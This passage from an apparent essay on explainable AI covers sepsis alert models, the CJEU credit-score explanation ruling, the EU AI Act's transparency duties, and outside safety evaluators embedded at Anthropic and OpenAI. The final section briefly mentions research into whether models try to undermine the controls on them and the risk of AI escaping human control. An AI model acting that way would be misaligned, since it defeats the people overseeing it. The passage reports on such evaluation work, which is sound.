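The last row covers patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, so Wong and colleagues left them out of the other results.

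A hospital that copied another's trigger score could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Even with the right score, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Wong and colleagues add that the published results for TREWS and Sepsis Watch are generally better than those for Epic's new version. The Sepsis Watch results come from a 2025 test at several sites by a team that included one of the system's developers. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's old version, slightly more than the 95 that had moved to the new one.

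Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, so its scores could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 by the definition used for Medicare's quality reports and 0.85 by the one public health agencies use for surveillance. The Sepsis-3 figure is inflated because two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

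### The argument from tested reliability

Two philosophical papers defend the use of medical systems that nobody can explain. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain.
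2. What justifies these treatments is evidence from careful tests that they work.
3. A plausible mechanism cannot replace that evidence, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have failed or done harm in practice.
4. Researchers can test the accuracy of a black box without knowing how it works.
5. Doctors may therefore use a black box that has passed such tests for a particular purpose, and a hospital that insists on an explainable but less accurate system may harm its patients.

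In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma judge an algorithm's reliability by systematic checks of the software and its results, tests of whether the results hold up when conditions vary, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. They also point out that doctors would need a reason to trust a second algorithm that explains the first. In their view, reliability can justify a doctor in believing an output, but deciding to act on it takes further thought about what is good for the patient.

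The sepsis systems support the second and third premises. Epic's first model was readable but performed poorly. Its less readable successor did better, although the new definition and local training probably account for some of the improvement. The fourth premise is true, but the tests have mostly been easier than those for drugs. A drug trial compares recovery in patients who get the drug with recovery in similar patients who do not. An AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and even a good ranking does not save lives if staff ignore it or already have the information.

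### Other hospitals, other patients

Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but a model's reliability depends on the patients and records it is used with. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so in at least one it did worse than guessing. An analysis by the news outlet STAT, mentioned in the Mayo Clinic article, found that the model's predictive value also fell over time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's other prediction tools also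 perform less well, and less consistently, in outside tests than in the company's own.

An alert can change its meaning even if the model stays equally good at telling patients apart. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases it catches, *c* the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone and *p* the share of all patients who have sepsis. The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis is then

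$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

In Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The system flagged 60% of them, along with 17% of the patients without sepsis, so only 13% of its alerts were correct, and staff faced about seven false alarms for each correct alert. If the system were equally accurate in a hospital where only 2% of patients had sepsis, 7% of its alerts would be correct, with about 14 false alarms for each correct alert.

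This objection calls for more testing, which explanations cannot replace. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients before relying on the alerts, and again whenever its patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Explanations could make this testing more efficient by showing the hospital which inputs matter most, and therefore which changes to watch for.

A second objection is that doctors cannot tell from a model's good average performance whether it is right about a particular patient. One of the AI specialists interviewed for a Dutch study, described below, thought that most doctors assume an AUC applies equally to every patient. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care. Reporting results for separate groups reduces the problem, but even these results cannot show whether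 the model is right about one patient.

An explanation can sometimes help staff recognize a misleading alert. Suppose an alert rests mainly on a high creatinine level, which can be a sign that sepsis is damaging the kidneys, but the patient has had kidney failure for years. A star marking creatinine as the main factor would let the doctor discount the alert at once. Duke's nurses would probably have reached the same conclusion from the patient's record, but more slowly. The need for an explanation therefore depends on what else staff can check and how long it takes. An alert to examine a patient needs less support than an alert to start treatment before there are visible signs of sepsis.

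### Trust in institutions

The third objection is that a doctor who gives or withholds antibiotics is responsible for that decision and may have to justify it to the patient, a colleague or a court. A high score is a poor justification. A doctor who examined the patient after an alert can give medical reasons instead, but this works less well when the alert is the main evidence. A doctor who cannot judge the system then has to rely on whoever approved it.

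*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI specialists about AI decision support in general, not sepsis alerts. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a system themselves, so they trusted its developers and the review boards and regulators that approve such systems. They cared less about how a model works than about its limits and how much weight to give its output.

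The clinicians were less sure what would happen if an output was wrong. Mingels and colleagues found that clinicians were poorly placed to respond because they lacked clear legal rules, standard training and guidance from their organisations. The researchers think explanations, validation or certification may not be enough to settle these worries. A hospital also has to decide who investigates a doubtful alert, who can switch the system off and how it will treat a doctor who overrode a correct alert or followed a wrong one. Duke had arranged part of this through its safety board and a committee that met monthly to discuss problems.

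Some clinicians tested systems informally by changing an input and watching the result. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old. This can teach a user how a model responds, but the resulting prediction is based on incorrect patient data, and nobody has checked whether it is more accurate than one based on the correct data.

Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, so the study is small and may overrepresent people interested in AI. It also reanalyses interviews from 2024 that were designed to find out what information clinicians wanted. It shows how some clinicians come to trust a system, but not whether the institutions they rely on deserve that trust. For example, when hospitals adopted Epic's first model, their approval gave doctors little indication of whether anyone had tested it there.

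One of the Dutch clinicians wanted AI systems tested in phases, as medicines are, with clear guidelines on what a developer must show before doctors use a system. For a sepsis alert, that could mean a silent test on local patients, then a trial that turns the alert on for randomly chosen wards or patients and counts deaths and unnecessary antibiotics, then regular checks for as long as the hospital uses it. Such trials are feasible. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised project, published in 2022, in which an emergency department sent sepsis warnings to doctors and pharmacists so that patients would get antibiotics sooner.

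## A refused phone contract and the European rules on explanation

A hospital and its doctors both want a sepsis alert to be right, but a firm that sells credit scores shares fewer interests with the people it scores badly. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm behind the assessment, how it had rated her, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In February 2025 the court ruled that she had a right to an explanation, but the ruling gave her much less help in finding out whether that explanation was true.

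### The customer's case

The customer, identified only as CK in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to this information when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The firm went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that she could not work out from this how the firm had arrived at her score, and that it had broken the law.

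CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the firm had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to advise on what the firm should disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor in the score, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The firm would also have to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

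The Vienna court had noticed that the information CK received from the firm showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The firm may have shown her a different profile from the one it prepared for the phone operator, or its description of the method may have been false. The CJEU did not decide which, but held that if the two results differed, the firm had to explain the actual one.

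The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused the contract. But Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer. Without that rule, the operator could have said it didn't know how the score worked, and the credit firm could have said it hadn't made any decision.

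### What the firm had to explain

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and the complexity of the firm's method is no excuse for not explaining it. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their view, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds for it.

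Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the firm had sent her a list of 461 weights, the number in the Colorado child-protection model, she would have had a perfectly faithful account of the model but would probably not have understood the refusal any better.

As an alternative, the court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. It did not make this compulsory. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the national court still has to settle the dispute itself.

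Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A firm that thinks an explanation would expose its secrets, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The customer should still receive some information.

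The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, since otherwise any firm could make one up. The CJEU requires the explanation to describe what the firm really did, but does not require the firm to give her the comparison scores on the expert's list. An authority or court can examine those scores in confidence. CK would mostly have to trust the explanation or persuade an authority or court to check the scores.

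### A credit score with two inputs

Suppose that a firm calculates its credit score from two facts:

$$\text{score} = 2x_1 + 5x_2$$

Here *x*₁ is the customer's monthly income in hundreds of euros and *x*₂ is the number of years at her current address. The firm accepts anyone who scores at least 60. The first row of the table shows an invented customer, and the other rows show changes that would have been just enough for the firm to accept her.

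| | Monthly income | Years at address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | €1,500 | 4 | 30 + 20 = 50 | Refused |
| Higher income | €2,000 | 4 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Accepted |
| Longer at the address | €1,500 | 6 | 30 + 30 = 60 | Accepted |
| Some of both | €1,750 | 5 | 35 + 25 = 60 | Accepted |

Each of the last three rows is a counterfactual explanation. "We would have accepted you with an income of €2,000" makes sense to someone who has never seen the formula. An explanation about the address could also expose a mistake. If the customer has really lived there for nine years, her score should have been 30 + 45 = 75.

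In Haag's pooled experiments, counterfactual explanations did not help people making decisions with an AI's advice. A refused customer has a different use for them, as grounds for challenging someone else's decision. They do not guarantee her a contract, though, because the firm may have changed its formula by the time she earns €2,000.

The firm has to choose which counterfactual to give her. One sensible rule is to report the smallest change, but income and years need a common scale before anyone can compare them:

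$$d = \frac{|x_1' - x_1|}{m_1} + \frac{|x_2' - x_2|}{m_2}$$

The values with a dash are the changed ones, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ set how much of each input counts as one unit of change. If the firm treats €500 of income and four years at an address as one unit each, the income change is 1 unit and the address change is 0.5, so the firm reports the address. If it treats €1,000 and one year as one unit each, the changes are 0.5 and 2, so it reports the income. The score is the same in both cases, and both explanations are true.

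People who have just moved to Austria have spent few years at their address, whatever they earn. A firm that always reported the income version would never reveal that its score counts against them.

Firms have some reason to worry that explanations will expose their secrets, because each exact counterfactual reveals one point at which refusal turns into acceptance. Two customers who compared the second and third rows and guessed that the score was a weighted sum could draw the whole dividing line. But reconstructing a real score with dozens of inputs would take far more customers, so this risk is a weak argument for refusing any one customer an explanation.

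### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

CK's right under the GDPR applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Most of the systems in the earlier cases only advised someone, such as a doctor or a screener. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers advisory systems too. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit.

Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to ensure that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Duke's one-page sheet on Sepsis Watch contains much of this kind of information. If a system can explain its outputs, the instructions must describe how. But Article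 13 does not clearly require an explanation of every output, so a well-documented black box could probably comply.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias. Good oversight needs these conditions, but they cannot guarantee it. In many experiments, participants could overrule the AI and still did so at the wrong times.

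Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers stand-alone high-risk systems, except those that manage critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. CK could therefore rely on the GDPR. Article 86 would matter more to a loan applicant turned down by a bank employee who had looked at a score and then made her own decision. The bank would have to explain what part the score played. A heatmap or list of Shapley values cannot show this, because it depends on how the employee used the score.

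An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the dates on which these articles apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gives credit assessment a later deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for both groups of high-risk system.

| Provision | Stand-alone systems, such as credit scores | Systems built into products under safety law |
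|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information for organisations | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading | Not covered |

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear because the article is in the Act's part on enforcement and remedies, not its chapter on high-risk systems. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not moved, and the amendment postpones only individual duties and certain categories of system, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. On that reading, people already have the right to an explanation. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. A bank could argue that its credit-scoring system does not legally count as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, and a court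 may have to settle the question.

The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the amendment clarified its scope. A credit-scoring system that a firm introduced before the deadline could be exempt from these duties until its provider significantly changes the design. A separate part of the Omnibus package would amend the GDPR itself, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, written in summer 2026, describes those changes as still under negotiation. The right that CK won is therefore the safest one for a refused phone customer to use in December 2026.

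### Who needs to know what

The three articles cover relations between providers, the organisations and staff that use their systems, and the people affected. The AI ecosystem also includes people who check on all of these, and they need different evidence.

| Party | What it needs to know | Evidence that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model depends on something it should not | Readable parts, or many explanations compared, followed by tests with altered inputs |
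| Organisation using the system | Whether it works on the organisation's own patients or customers | The provider's instructions and a silent test on local records |
| Staff who see the output | When to overrule it | What the output rests on, in terms they can check, and the results of past cases |
| Person affected | Why the decision went against them and how to change it | The data used, a counterfactual explanation, and a contact with the power to reverse the decision |
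| Auditor or outside evaluator | Whether the provider's claims are true | Access to models, records and employees that the auditor selects |
| Regulator or court | Whether the system and its explanations obey the law | The full method in confidence, and results for different groups |
| Legislators and the public | Whether the auditors and regulators are doing their job | Published findings, with a clear account of anything left out |

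An explanation of a single output is the main evidence in only two of these rows, staff and the person affected. Staff can often compare the explanation with a circuit board, a patient or a family's records. The person affected usually has only the explanation, which the other party to the dispute provides.

### An explanation from an opponent

The fifth step in the case for explainable AI is that the checks available to each party give the whole ecosystem grounds for trust. This is plausible among colleagues. When Shapley values pointed Hitachi ABB's engineers to two production steps, everyone involved wanted fewer faulty chips, nobody stood to gain from a misleading attribution, and the factory could test it. A credit firm, by contrast, saves itself trouble if a refused customer reads its explanation and gives up.

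The firm could mislead her without lying. It could explain the invented score with feature attribution instead, comparing the customer with an average as Sibyl did. The average applicant might earn €2,500 and have lived at the same address for five years. Compared with that person, the customer loses 20 points for income and 5 for her address. The average accepted applicant in her district might earn €1,700 and have lived at the same address for nine years. Compared with that person, she loses 4 points for income and 25 for her address. Both calculations are correct, but the main reason for her lower score changes from income to address.

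A colleague choosing between explanations may also choose badly, but unlike an opponent has no motive to pick one that hides a problem. A true explanation from the credit firm shows that income could have made the difference, but not that income mattered most or that the score contains nothing the customer could object to.

Rules could give firms less freedom to choose what an explanation includes. A regulator might fix the comparison group in advance, or require firms to give the smallest change to each input that would be enough on its own to alter the decision. The Vienna expert's list would go further, because a specialist working for CK could use it to recalculate her score. But most customers would not understand the list, a problem the CJEU recognised with formulas. Customers can use a short explanation, but it leaves the firm the most freedom to select what to include, so someone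 else needs to see the longer version.

The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority could take the records of 1,000 refused applicants, change each one as the firm's explanation described, and recalculate the scores. If raising an applicant's income to €2,000 still left her score below 60, the explanation was false. To find out whether true explanations left out something important, the authority would need other checks, such as comparing refusal rates for new arrivals and long-term residents with similar incomes. In a dispute, then, trust depends more on this kind of inspection than on the explanation.

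### Letting outsiders look

Inspectors can pursue questions that a company would rather not raise. But an inspection costs far more than a letter to a customer, so it suits a whole system or company better than a single refusal. In late 2026, two leading AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators examined models and safety practices, not individual decisions, but they ran into some of the same difficulties as CK.

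Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

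METR soon had to work within those limits when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still share its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle every question. Still, METR saw the evidence before choosing an interpretation, and its readers know roughly where the gaps are, whereas CK had neither advantage.

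OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Goodfire, and the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

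Transluce's published terms show how much control OpenAI keeps. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, to written reasoning that OpenAI does not normally release, and to selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the findings without redactions.

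Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for a longer pilot, lasting four months, to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo has already had reason to use that right. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

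In all these arrangements, the company under inspection agreed to give the inspectors access and helped set the terms. Some inspectors also depend on the company for money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still controls access.

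Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told a conference in October that evaluators need the right expertise as well as better access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic problem. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make precise claims about it that an outsider could prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, because nobody can develop safety standards by relying on private judgments. A credit score is easier to inspect, because an authority can run it again with a different income and see whether the result changes.

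The question of who may check the inspectors has since come up in the British Parliament, where a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing material could help rival developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter with the same title sent that day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), argued that Anthropic could keep information from competitors and still show it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. His proposal is close to the CJEU's solution for trade secrets, except that the GDPR requires a company to hand the material over, whereas Byrne's letter was a request.
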